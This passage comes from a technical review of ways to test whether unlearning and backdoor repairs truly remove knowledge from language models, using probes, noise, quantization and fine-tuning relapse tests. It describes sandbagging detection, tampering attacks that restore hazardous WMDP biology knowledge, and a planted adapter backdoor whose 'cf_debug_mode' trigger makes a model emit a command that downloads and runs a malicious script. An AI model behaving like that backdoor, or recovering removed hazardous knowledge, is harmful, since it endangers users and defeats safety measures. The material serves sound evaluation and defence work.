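A version with nine secrets gives better evidence, because the probe had to classify secrets left out of its training. The researchers trained the network to imitate the outputs of a clean network that had never memorised the secrets. The lowest probability of any secret fell from 0.98 to 0.00003, close to the clean network's level. The probe still scored 92% on the retrained network, compared with 66% on the clean one, so a trace had survived, whether or not the retrained network could still use it.

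In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from such traces whether someone could recover the knowledge. For each question about Harry Potter, they replaced the name with a generic description and subtracted the model's activations for one version from those for the other. If a model knows the subject, the differences for many questions should point the same way. In all ten models tested, the differences were more scattered for questions about invented authors than for those about Harry Potter. Part of that contrast may arise because the Harry Potter questions share a single fictional world.

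More scatter after unlearning went with less knowledge returning when the prompt included worked examples, but the correlation was about −0.5, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. For other kinds of attack, different measures predicted recovery, and the direction of the relationship could change. The method may help rank unlearning techniques, but it cannot show that the knowledge has been removed from a particular model.

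### Adding noise and deleting neurons

If a model's knowledge is intact and only shallowly suppressed, random noise might break the suppression before it damages the knowledge. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to look for models that deliberately underperform. Noise should worsen the performance of a model that isn't doing this, so a clear improvement is suspicious.

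Testers often report the best result from many attempts. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), for example, divides the highest accuracy across all noise levels and random seeds by the accuracy without noise. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%, and the tester tries 20 settings with 100 independent questions each. Even if the noise did nothing, the best result would typically be about 59%, a ratio of nearly 1.2. The reference model should therefore get the same number of attempts.

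If adding noise to a model's weights doesn't improve its performance, that is very weak evidence that a capability has been removed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares methods for recovering abilities that researchers had deliberately locked. Two versions of Mistral showed the ability only when the prompt contained a password. Adding noise to their weights raised accuracy to about 16%, but putting five worked examples in the prompt raised it to 58% and 51%. Two other models had been "circuit-broken", meaning training had disrupted the activations behind the ability. Noise gave 0.0% and 0.1%, while supplying the first words of the answer gave 61% and 25%.

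Adding noise to a model's activations has given mixed results. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add noise to the words that name the forgotten subject, record how the activations change, and feed the difference back in while the model answers. In a small test of 35 questions on a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the overlap with the right answers rose from 0.57 to 0.65, compared with 0.97 for the original model. Telling the model to play an absolutely obedient agent raised it further, to 0.78.

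Among Llama 3 models that had unlearned facts about 30 public figures, the noise method raised one score from 0.27 to 0.54 and lowered another from 0.59 to 0.49. Some unlearned models scored higher than the original before any noise was added, so small changes in this measure are weak evidence.

*Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* reports that some models can distinguish two kinds of noise, so a capable model might also be able to recognise a noise test.

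Pruning is more selective because the tester chooses what to disable. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a version in which the tester ranks neurons separately by their influence on the unlearning and on general ability. The tester then sets to zero those that rank high on the first list but not on the second. If the knowledge comes back, the unlearning depended on a few neurons that were blocking it. Jain and colleagues revived abilities in their toy models in much the same way. The test fails if the same neurons strongly influence both the unlearning and general ability, or if the suppression is spread across too many neurons.

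### Rounding the weights

Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, gives the clearest results of any disturbance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that it can undo unlearning. The simplest method rounds each weight w to a multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = largest weight in the group / 2^(N−1)

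and N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight is 200 and unlearning has moved another weight from 3 to 8. At 4 bits the step is 25, so both values round to 0 and the change is lost. At 8 bits the step is about 1.6, and the rounded values are 3.1 and 7.8. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to protect the rest of the model, so coarse rounding can wipe out the unlearning while most of the knowledge survives.

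The team tested models that had learned a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Unlearned models whose training included a retain term kept on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. The scores for answering questions about the forgotten news articles show why a retrained model is essential here:

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
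|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 27.1 | 50.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rounding hardly affected the retrained model, but it brought the model in the third row almost to the level of the rounded original. Plain gradient ascent passed only because it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the articles it was meant to retain.

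Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give smaller figures for the news articles, about 13% at full precision and 54% at 4 bits. These match the scores for reproducing articles word for word. The retrained model reaches 36% of the original's score on that measure, so only the rise above 36% is evidence of hidden knowledge.

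Newer methods resist rounding better. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during unlearning and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. This lowered the 4-bit score in the third row from 50.9 to 33.0, slightly below the retrained model's, but the model also lost some knowledge of the articles it was meant to keep. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the changes in an adapter so that they are large enough to survive rounding. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of the unlearned knowledge at 8 or 4 bits on the news and book data or on WMDP. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the knowledge score by 9.4 points on news and lowered it by 5.4 on books.

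A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, though. Rounding reverses only small changes, and a large change can block access to knowledge without deleting it. If the developer simulated rounding during unlearning, a pass mainly shows that the simulation worked. The test is still worth running because it takes little compute and many users will quantize the model anyway.

### Comparing the model with its earlier self

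A verifier who also has the model from before the repair can see what the repair changed. This requires the original weights, a matching architecture, and confidence that the developer has supplied the right file. People who repair a downloaded model usually have all this, but an outside auditor of a commercial model has to ask the developer for the original model.

Sometimes a list of the changed weights is enough to show, without a probe, that the old features survived. Gao and colleagues applied standard unlearning methods to the last layer alone, and accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to zero or nearly zero. The earlier layers had not changed, so they still computed the same features. Changes throughout the network don't by themselves show that the features are gone, because the changes can be so small that rounding the weights erases them.

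A more informative comparison is to move parts of the original model into the repaired one. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) restores activations or groups of weights and measures how much of the knowledge returns. Suppose the loss on a fact is 0.1 nats in the original model and 4.6 after unlearning. If restoring one component lowers the loss to 0.5, that component accounts for 4.1 nats of the 4.5-nat increase, or 91%. The verifier then has to find out what the component does, because the facts were probably still in the repaired model if the component only controls when the model retrieves them, but if the component stores the facts, restoring it just put them back.

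The verifier can run a similar test on activations by averaging the difference between the original and repaired models' activations on text about the unwanted subjects, then removing that direction from the repaired model. If the knowledge returns, the repair was mostly a shift in one direction, and anyone with both models could reverse it.

### Which traces justify suspicion

| Finding | What it justifies | What to rule out |
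|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or behaviour returns after noise, pruning or rounding | Rejecting the claim of removal | The same rise in a reference model, or a lucky best attempt |
| The layers that held the features are unchanged | Rejecting any claim that the weights no longer hold them | A mistake about which layers held them |
| A probe score clearly above the retrained band | A relapse test aimed at that information | A poor list of bad data, or a probe that recognises only words |
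| A probe score below the band | A check for reversed labels and lost harmless knowledge | Chance variation between retrained models |
| A probe score above chance, with no reference model | Very little | Features that any similar model would have |

Finding no traces supports a much weaker conclusion, because each test covers only certain layers, directions and kinds of disturbance. When Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to hide its memorised passages from linear probes, a new linear probe at layer three scored only 55%. The best of eight kinds of classifier still scored 79% there, and probing the deepest layer gave 93%. A developer could produce the same effect without meaning to deceive anyone by trying several repairs and keeping the one with the lowest probe score.

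Even if a probe scores no better than chance, the model may quickly relearn what was removed. In the tiny network, the probe scored exactly 50% after the entries for the secret's tokens were blanked. After an edit to the same part of the network, two training steps brought the secret back, though again there was no clean network for comparison.

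## Relapse tests for knowledge and capabilities

A relapse test trains a copy of the repaired model a little further and measures whether the missing knowledge returns faster than a reference model learns it. It can find knowledge that prompts and probes miss, but the extra training can also teach the model that knowledge. If a tester retrains a model on the sentence "The World Health Organization was founded in 1948" and the model then gives the right year, it may have remembered the year or just learned it from the sentence.

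The relapse test in *BLADE* (2026) retrains unlearned models for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on the same facts that they should have forgotten, then asks for those facts. A model that had lost the facts completely would also improve, so improvement doesn't show that the knowledge was still there before retraining.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by retraining on one set of facts and testing on another:

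1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another. One of their datasets consists of major events of the twentieth century and the years in which they happened.
2. Split the facts at random into a training set, T, and a validation set, V.
3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Retrain a copy of the unlearned model on T alone.
5. Test it on V.

Suppose T contains the year Pac-Man was released (1980) and V contains the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975). The model can't work out the second date from the first. If the retrained model picks 1975 for the king and does similarly well on the rest of V, the dates must still have been in its weights before retraining. Retraining on T can recover them because the developer unlearned both sets in the same way. If the unlearning only blocked access to the facts, restoring access to T tends to restore access to V as well.

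Deeb and Roger divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, using four parts (628 questions) as T and one as V. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the result would not depend on one format. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

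The tester gives the original model the same retraining because training on T can also make a model better at answering this type of question. Without this step, the tester would count that improvement as recovered knowledge.

They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the material worth keeping. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% for all three methods. If the original model got 75% of V right after retraining, the unlearned one would get at least 66%. Making the unlearning stronger did not help much. In one run, RMU was so strong that accuracy on the material worth keeping fell to 25%, yet the model still answered many of the forgotten questions after retraining.

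Guessing raises the recovery rate too. Suppose that after retraining the original model scores 80%, the unlearned model 32%, and a reference model that never had the facts 30%. The recovery rate is 40%, which looks like a large relapse, but the reference model would have scored 37.5% by the same formula. A tester who has a reference model can correct for this:

share of the gap recovered = (unlearned − reference) / (original − reference)

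where all three accuracies come from after retraining. In this example the share is 2/50, or 4%. If the unlearned model had scored 72%, it would be 84%.

### Facts that leak into one another

The design works only if T contains no information about V. Deeb and Roger checked this for a dataset of random names with random birth years. They retrained a model that had never been exposed to any of these birth years, and its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

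In an earlier version of the same dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the forgotten information. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them. This reversed the result for two of the three unlearning methods, where retraining then failed to recover most of the birthdays.

WMDP has more serious overlaps, since many of its questions rely on the same information or skill. Deeb and Roger filtered its biology and cybersecurity questions aggressively, keeping 785 of 3,260. Most of the discarded questions were probably fine, but a tester who splits the full benchmark at random can't assume that one half reveals nothing about the other.

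Skills are even harder to test, because training on half of a set of programming exercises would help any model with the other half, whether or not it had learned to program before. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method doesn't cover such capabilities. For these, the tester has to compare how fast the repaired model and a reference model learn.

### What a low recovery rate leaves open

The birthdays also differ from the other datasets in that Deeb and Roger taught them to the model by fine-tuning. Recovery rates for the birthdays were below 35%, close to what guessing would give, after gradient ascent with a retain term and after training on wrong answers, but still high after RMU. So facts that a researcher has recently planted may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. This evidence comes from one dataset, but it is a reason to distrust an unlearning method whose developers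 have tested it only on planted facts.

A low rate can also mean that retraining failed to recover knowledge the model still had. To test how well the method detects such knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model whose knowledge they knew was intact. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays until it got 98% right, then froze those layers and did the unlearning in the second half. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the model had to suppress particular people's birthdays rather than the whole subject. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T soon brought it back to 83%.

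That is encouraging, but all the blocking was in the same half of the network. Deeb and Roger expect that retraining on T might leave V blocked if a method blocked each fact in a different place. A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence that the knowledge survived, but how strongly a low rate supports removal depends on how thoroughly the tester searched for better ways to retrain.

### How little retraining it takes

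Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of unlearning methods under attack, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to remove the biology knowledge that WMDP measures. They saved eight versions of the model as each method ran and added one model that others had published, for a total of 65. They tried 11 attacks on each model. Five of the attacks search for prompts, and six tamper with the activations or weights, including several kinds of fine-tuning.

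These are some results for the best version from each method. The last column is a score out of 10 for written conversation.

| Model | WMDP biology before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
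| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

ELM trains a model to answer as if it did not know the subject, but tampering fully restored the original model's score. Testing with prompts alone is not enough. For example, with representation rerouting, the "circuit-breaking" method from the noise tests, the best prompt attack raised the score by two points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40.

TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Its 36% is much better than the other results, but the last column shows that the model could barely hold a conversation. Such severe damage may itself prevent a model from relearning, so a relapse test needs to check general ability before and after retraining.

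Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reverse unlearning within 16 steps, although they also list runs of 25 and 50 steps. In the shortest run, they made a single update using 64 passages from harmless biology papers, and the WMDP score rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The models could hardly have learned a quarter of the benchmark from so little text.

### Eleven attacks, about three kinds of weakness

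Che and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the results of the 11 attacks on the 65 models. This technique looks for a few underlying scores, called components, that can reproduce most of a large table. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation in how much the attacks recovered, which suggests that the attacks were not measuring 11 separate properties of the models.

Passing many similar attacks is weaker evidence of removal than passing the same number of different ones. The results of the five prompt attacks were the most similar, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, so a tester who has run four of them learns little from the fifth. Fine-tuning on biology text gave different results from the other attacks, and its variants also differed from one another. A tester with time for only a few attacks should choose different kinds, including more than one kind of fine-tuning.

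Fine-tuning also gives a cautious estimate of how much prompt attacks might recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning approaches recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. The British AI Security Institute then tried its own attack, whose details most of the team did not know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A company that never releases its weights therefore also has a reason to run relapse tests, because if fine-tuning recovers little, a prompt probably will too.

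However, all these models descend from a single Llama model, and the pattern did not carry over well to other questions. The gains that tampering produced on WMDP were poor predictors of scores on the institute's separate test of biology capabilities.

### Do all capable models relearn quickly?

A good language model learns almost anything quickly, so a fast relapse on its own doesn't show that the knowledge was still in the model. Testers therefore compare its speed with that of a reference model that has the same general ability and lacks only the knowledge in question. If the tested model relearns the material faster, general learning ability doesn't explain the difference.

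Such learning can be slow, as O'Brien and colleagues found with models they pretrained on filtered data. Their stricter filter used a list of terms associated with the unwanted biology and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best models protected after pretraining. By contrast, Che and colleagues needed between one and a few dozen steps to restore most of what unlearned models had lost. The two teams used different models and settings, so their results don't support an exact ratio, but the difference is far too large to be explained by general learning ability.

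O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, while circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge. The articles had nothing to do with the subject, so the circuit-broken models could only have got the knowledge from their own weights, which makes this a particularly clean relapse test.

Keeping knowledge out of a model's weights offers limited protection, though, because the model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit-breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked once the team had both fine-tuned a model and supplied the text. So even if a model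 has lost some knowledge, we can infer little about what it can do with a search engine.

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help with a model that already exists. Distillation may be a cheaper way to get a similar result. The developer trains a new model to imitate the existing model's outputs on text that excludes the unwanted subject. The new model starts from random weights, so it can't inherit features that unlearning failed to erase. It can still learn anything the existing model's outputs reveal, so it needs its own relapse test. O'Brien and colleagues credit Lee and co-workers with a proof of concept in 2025. It covered models of up to 500 million weights and at most 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning, so it is not yet known how well the approach works on large models.

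### Learning rates, optimizers and seeds

The same model can pass or fail depending on how the tester retrains it. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, matters a great deal. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained published models at five learning rates. They used 1,020 WMDP biology questions for training and 255 others for testing, repeated each run with three random seeds, and stopped when a model passed 60%, broke down, or reached 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps to pass 60%:

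| Model | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | Stopped at 56% | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | Stopped at 31% | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | Stopped at 44% | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| Pretrained on filtered data | – | – | Stopped at 48% | 126 |

Someone who tried only the lowest learning rate would have concluded that TAR works, because the model had gained almost nothing after 510 steps. At five times that rate, it passed 60% in about 126 steps. None of the earlier methods in the paper held up across the whole range of learning rates. Deeb and Roger found something similar with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. After a longer search over learning rates and training times, they got as much accuracy from the protected model as from the original.

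The bottom row is harder to interpret, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model also passed 60%, even though it had never seen most of the relevant text. Retraining on questions from the same benchmark must therefore teach a model a good deal, either through facts that the questions share or through habits such as picking the longest answer. The 60% line is also well above the 48% that the original Llama scored before any retraining. The experiment shows that none of these methods stops a model from relearning the subject, but not that all of them left the knowledge in place.

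The speeds are more useful for that purpose. At the highest learning rate, the RMU model took 23 steps, TAR 66 and the filtered model 126. We would expect that order if RMU had left the most knowledge behind. But the filtered model has a different design from Llama and had much less training, so it may just learn more slowly. A fair reference model for the Llama rows would be a Llama pretrained on filtered data, which only Meta, Llama's developer, could make.

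A relapse test needs more than one run. The 223 steps in the table is a mean across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 248 steps. Those figures are consistent with two runs passing 60% after about 80 steps and the third still being below it at step 510. With a single seed, a tester could have reported either a quick relapse or none.

The optimizer, the rule that turns the loss into changes to the weights, can matter even more. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tested five optimizer settings and found that three did not work as attacks. Plain stochastic gradient descent recovered nothing from any model. Adafactor ruined every model it trained. Before trusting a test that recovers nothing, a tester should show that the same settings can recover knowledge from a model known to contain it, such as Deeb and Roger's model with birthdays hidden in its first half.

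Some evaluations use the same setting for every model on the grounds that this treats them equally. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrains on 50 of the forgotten documents for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, and claims only to rank the models at that setting. This limit is sensible, but the ranking can change with the setting. In Rosati and colleagues' runs at the lowest learning rate, a model treated with the RepNoise method relapsed slightly less than one treated with the NPO method (47% against 51% after 510 steps). At the next higher rate, the RepNoise model passed 60% after 40 steps, sooner than the NPO model, which took 66.

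### Harmless data that brings knowledge back

Retraining can restore forgotten knowledge even if the new data does not contain it, or is about a different subject. Researchers call this *benign relearning*. In one early example, a team made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, after which the model reproduced the passage.

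The obvious explanation is that the descriptions were about the same subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the sentences matters more. They used a dataset of questions about 200 invented authors and made a model unlearn ten of them. The test was whether the model would again give those authors' full names. They retrained it on one of two harmless sets:

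- other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born;
- questions asking for the full names of different authors, worded like the forgotten ones.

To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they calculated

similarity = 1 − (edits / length of the longer sentence)

where "edits" is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other. "Born in 1948" and "born in 1956", ignoring the capital, differ by two characters out of twelve, so their similarity is 0.83. The name questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, and the other questions about the same authors 0.23.

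After 50 steps of gradient ascent, no amount of retraining on the same authors brought the names back, but a few steps on the similarly worded questions did. Yoon and colleagues traced this to the stock phrase that began all the forgotten answers, some version of "The full name of the author is". Unlearning had raised the loss on these words more than on the names. Training on the same words with other names restored the phrase, and the model then completed it with the forgotten name.

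Yoon and colleagues rephrased the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning them. After 50 steps of unlearning, the names did not return, even when the model was retrained on the similarly worded set. This improvement takes little effort, and it also left the model performing better. But it may mainly defend against the retraining data they had in mind, so a verifier should try other sentence forms as well.

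These findings limit the protection a fine-tuning service can offer. It can reject customers' data about dangerous subjects, but it has no good reason to reject harmless questions that happen to share the forgotten questions' wording. A tester should therefore include some of these questions, along with text on the forbidden subject and ordinary text that shares neither the subject nor the wording. Mixtures are also worth trying. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, training on a blend of forgotten and retained material recovered more of the lost knowledge than training on paraphrased forgotten material or data from a single source.

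### When to stop and what to count

Yoon and colleagues also explain why an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had found subject matter so important. BLUR trained models for one epoch on datasets of different sizes, so models given larger datasets trained for more steps and had more chance to relapse. The amount of recovered knowledge also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak.

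When Yoon and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and used the best score reached during training, datasets on related subjects lost most of their advantage. For questions about Harry Potter, training on the meaningless placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" raised the score about as much as training on descriptions of Harry Potter. Placeholder text contains no information about Harry Potter, which suggests that the model had retained some of the knowledge. However, the score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the original model's, so some of the rise may come from a damaged model becoming fluent again.

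As in the noise tests, luck raises the best score over many steps, so the reference model should get the same number of chances. Publishing the whole curve for both models is better still. A single threshold such as 60% discards most of the information, and if a model has not crossed it when the test ends, the tester knows only the minimum number of steps it would need. Similarly, if a patient's virus has not returned by the end of a five-week trial, the trial shows only that it would take more than five weeks to return, if it returns at all.

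Different starting scores can also make comparisons of relearning speed misleading. A model that scores 40% before retraining may reach a threshold sooner than one that scores 25%, even if it relearns more slowly. The tester can instead compare gains in score, or choose versions of the models that start from the same score.

### Methods that slow a relapse

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, compared their unlearning method, LOCUS, with gradient ascent across the whole model. LOCUS is designed to find the parts of a model that contribute most to answers on a hazardous subject and confine the unlearning to those parts. On an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, it lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of general performance. Gradient ascent reached about the same WMDP score but kept only 87.4% of general performance.

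In the relapse test, the models from all the methods started with a score of about 40%. When retrained on the same subject, the LOCUS models regained the knowledge more slowly than the others, but they still regained much of it. Das and Roy describe the recovery as delayed, not prevented. A score of 40% is well above guessing, so some of the knowledge may have been available without any retraining.

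*RepSelect* (2026) measures the probability that an 8-billion-weight Llama gives to the correct answers to 95 biology questions, taking the highest value over ten epochs of retraining. This was 3.8% for a model unlearned with RepSelect, 14.8% for one unlearned with NPO, and 16.8% for the original. By this measure, RepSelect removed most of the knowledge and NPO almost none. To confirm that RepSelect removed all of it, one would also need to give the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge. That model might score 3.8% or close to zero.

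Even a large delay in relearning doesn't prove that any knowledge has been removed. Rosati and colleagues built a defence, SpecDef, that leaves all the knowledge in the model but makes the model extremely hard to train. Suppose one operation in a network multiplies a number by 2. SpecDef would replace it with two operations that multiply by 20,000 and 0.0001, which gives the same result for every input. But if training then adds 0.0001 to each weight, the original multiplier changes from 2 to 2.0001, while the combined multiplier of the pair changes from 2 to about 4. Training updates of normal size therefore wreck the model, and tiny updates teach it nothing.

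With a multiplier of 10,000 on five of its layers, an unlearned Llama model broke down within about ten training steps at every learning rate tested. Its scores on general tests hardly changed even with much larger multipliers. It would look like the best removal on record in a relapse test, but anyone who notices the multipliers can remove their effect by multiplying the paired steps in the model's computation back together. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker can undo any defence of this type by adding layers, and that the amount to be added grows in proportion to the size of the model. For a small model with every layer protected, this meant making it about four to ten times larger.

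SpecDef is useful against accidents, since a customer who fine-tunes a model protected with it will break the model before reviving anything that was removed. It also gives verifiers a reason to check, in every relapse test, whether the copy can learn something new and harmless with the same settings. If it can't, the absence of a relapse is no evidence of what its weights contain.

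## Relapse tests for backdoors

Deeb and Roger's method of retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others doesn't work for backdoors, because a backdoor is a single association and the retraining examples have to contain it. The tester instead retrains a copy of the model on a few examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour, then tries the trigger on other prompts. This test relies entirely on comparing the results with those from a clean model retrained the same way.

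### One epoch or two

Fu and Gao trained an adapter for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 harmless technical requests and 50 poisoned ones. Each poisoned request ended with a comment containing "cf_debug_mode", and its answer was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. For the relapse test, they merged the repaired adapter, whose backdoor success rate was now 0%, into the base model, attached a blank adapter, and trained it on five poisoned examples. They also trained a blank adapter on the clean base model in the same way, and tested both models on 12 new prompts after each epoch.

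After one epoch, attack success was 100% for the repaired model and 0% for the clean one. After two epochs it was 100% for both.

Results after two epochs alone would not have shown whether the repair worked. A tester might have concluded that it had failed or, if they also retrained the clean model, that the repaired model was as good as clean. The test needs enough retraining to revive a suppressed backdoor but too little to teach a new one, and the right amount differs between behaviours. When the planted reply was a Chinese phishing message instead of a command, the clean base model already gave it on 25% of prompts after one epoch. The tester should therefore retrain the clean model first and look for amounts of retraining after which it still rarely gives the planted reply. Updates are a better measure than epochs because one epoch over five examples can mean one update or five, depending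 on the batch size.

### First-epoch loss

Attack success is a coarse measure because a model that gets most of the malicious command right still scores zero. Fu and Gao also recorded the loss on the five examples during the first epoch, which was 0.399 for the repaired model and 2.270 for the clean one. These losses correspond to typical per-token probabilities of 67% and 10%, so the repaired model was already close to producing the command.

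First-epoch loss is most useful where attack success is stuck at 0% or 100%, but it has no fixed passing threshold. In the main experiment, a more thorough repair with a loss of 1.56 relapsed on 42% of prompts. Another repaired adapter, with three triggers and three commands, had a higher loss of 1.65 but relapsed on every prompt. Testers therefore have to compare a repaired model's loss with that of a clean model trained on the same examples.

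### What the repair left behind

Of the two matrices that make up the adapter, B had eight columns, so everything the adapter contributed at a given matrix was a mixture of eight directions. Fu and Gao measured how that contribution changed when they added a suffix to a prompt, found the direction u in which it changed most, and took that direction out of B:

B′ = B − u(uᵀB)

The repaired adapter can no longer push the activations along u, but the trigger also affects them in other directions. If an arrow 10 units long reaches 8 units east and 6 units north, deleting the eastward part leaves an arrow 6 units long. Measured by length in this way, 58% of the trigger's effect remained in the repaired model, which was too little to produce the command but enough to speed up retraining.

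Fu and Gao then removed more directions, one at a time, from both B and A. With 58% or 37% of the effect left, the backdoor returned on all 12 prompts after one epoch. With 28% left, it returned on nine, with 23% on five, with 17% on one, and with 12% on none. The loss rose at every step, from 0.42 to 1.98.

They conclude that the head start had gone by the last step. A little of it seems to have survived, since the loss of 1.98 is still below the clean model's 2.27. They also randomly scrambled the B matrices of two poisoned adapters, which destroys the route from trigger to command, and those adapters had losses of 2.26 and 2.37. The gap is small and comes from few runs, but a verifier who had promised "no head start" should not ignore it.

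The scrambled adapters were part of a check on whether adapter size matters. Scrambling removed the head start without changing the adapter's size. Adding random noise until the adapter was more than twice its original size did not remove the head start, and the backdoor returned on every prompt after one epoch. How much a repair changes the weights is therefore a poor guide to what it removed.

The result also depends on whether the adapter is merged before retraining. Once BA is merged into the base weights, retraining depends only on the product, not on A and B separately. If a user instead continues training the repaired adapter, A still responds to the trigger. Fu and Gao found that the first update in this case pushed the weights back towards the deleted direction in all 168 adapted matrices, with about 31 times the strength expected for a random direction. A relapse test should cover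 both merged and unmerged retraining, since people do both.

### How other repairs compare

These results are for the same small model and the same five examples. Every model in the table reached 100% by the third epoch.

| Repair or control | Before retraining | One epoch | Two epochs | First-epoch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one direction from B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Prune four of the eight channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | – |
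| Truncate B's largest component | 0% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Orthogonalise, protecting a useful direction | 58% | 100% | 100% | 0.08 |
| Remove six directions from A and B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| The same, plus directions from a clean adapter | 0% | 0% | 25% | 2.65 |
| Delete the adapter's effect (B = 0) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Adapter trained on 100 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 67% | 2.41 |
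| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |

Pruning switches off the channels that are least active on clean prompts, and truncation deletes the strongest part of B, regardless of what that part does. Truncation changed B by 36%, compared with 19% for removing the trigger direction, but the backdoor came back just as quickly.

The orthogonalisation row tests Fu and Gao's adaptation of NEEDLE and probably understates how well the original method works. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) applies NEEDLE to a whole model, which has thousands of directions. It reports that the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests, so deleting it carelessly makes the model more likely to comply with those requests. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, and it reduced attack success on code-injection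 backdoors to 0%. Fu and Gao's version instead protects the main useful direction of an adapter. The adapter has only eight directions, so its useful direction overlapped heavily with the backdoor, and protecting it left about 55% of the backdoor's main component in place. Anyone who repairs a model this way should test its refusals as well as its backdoor.

Of the repairs in the table, only deleting the adapter's effect reproduces the clean base model. Discarding the whole adapter is safer than setting B to zero and keeping the file, because A still holds information about the trigger from training, and someone could resume training from it.

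The adapters in the last two rows resist the backdoor longer than a base model that never saw it. The clean examples, which were technical requests with proper answers, taught the model a habit that training on the five poisoned examples then had to undo. This is why its loss on the poisoned examples started higher. Fu and Gao checked this by randomly rotating the directions in which the clean adapter acts, which kept its size and the strength of each component but scrambled what it had learned. Attack success after two epochs went from 42% back to 100%, and the loss fell to 2.31.

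A repaired adapter that also does useful work should therefore be compared with both the base model and a clean adapter trained for the same work. If it were compared only with the base model, benign training could hide a real head start in relearning the backdoor. For example, the repair with added clean directions has a loss of 2.65, which is well above the base model's 2.27 but below the clean adapter's 3.02.

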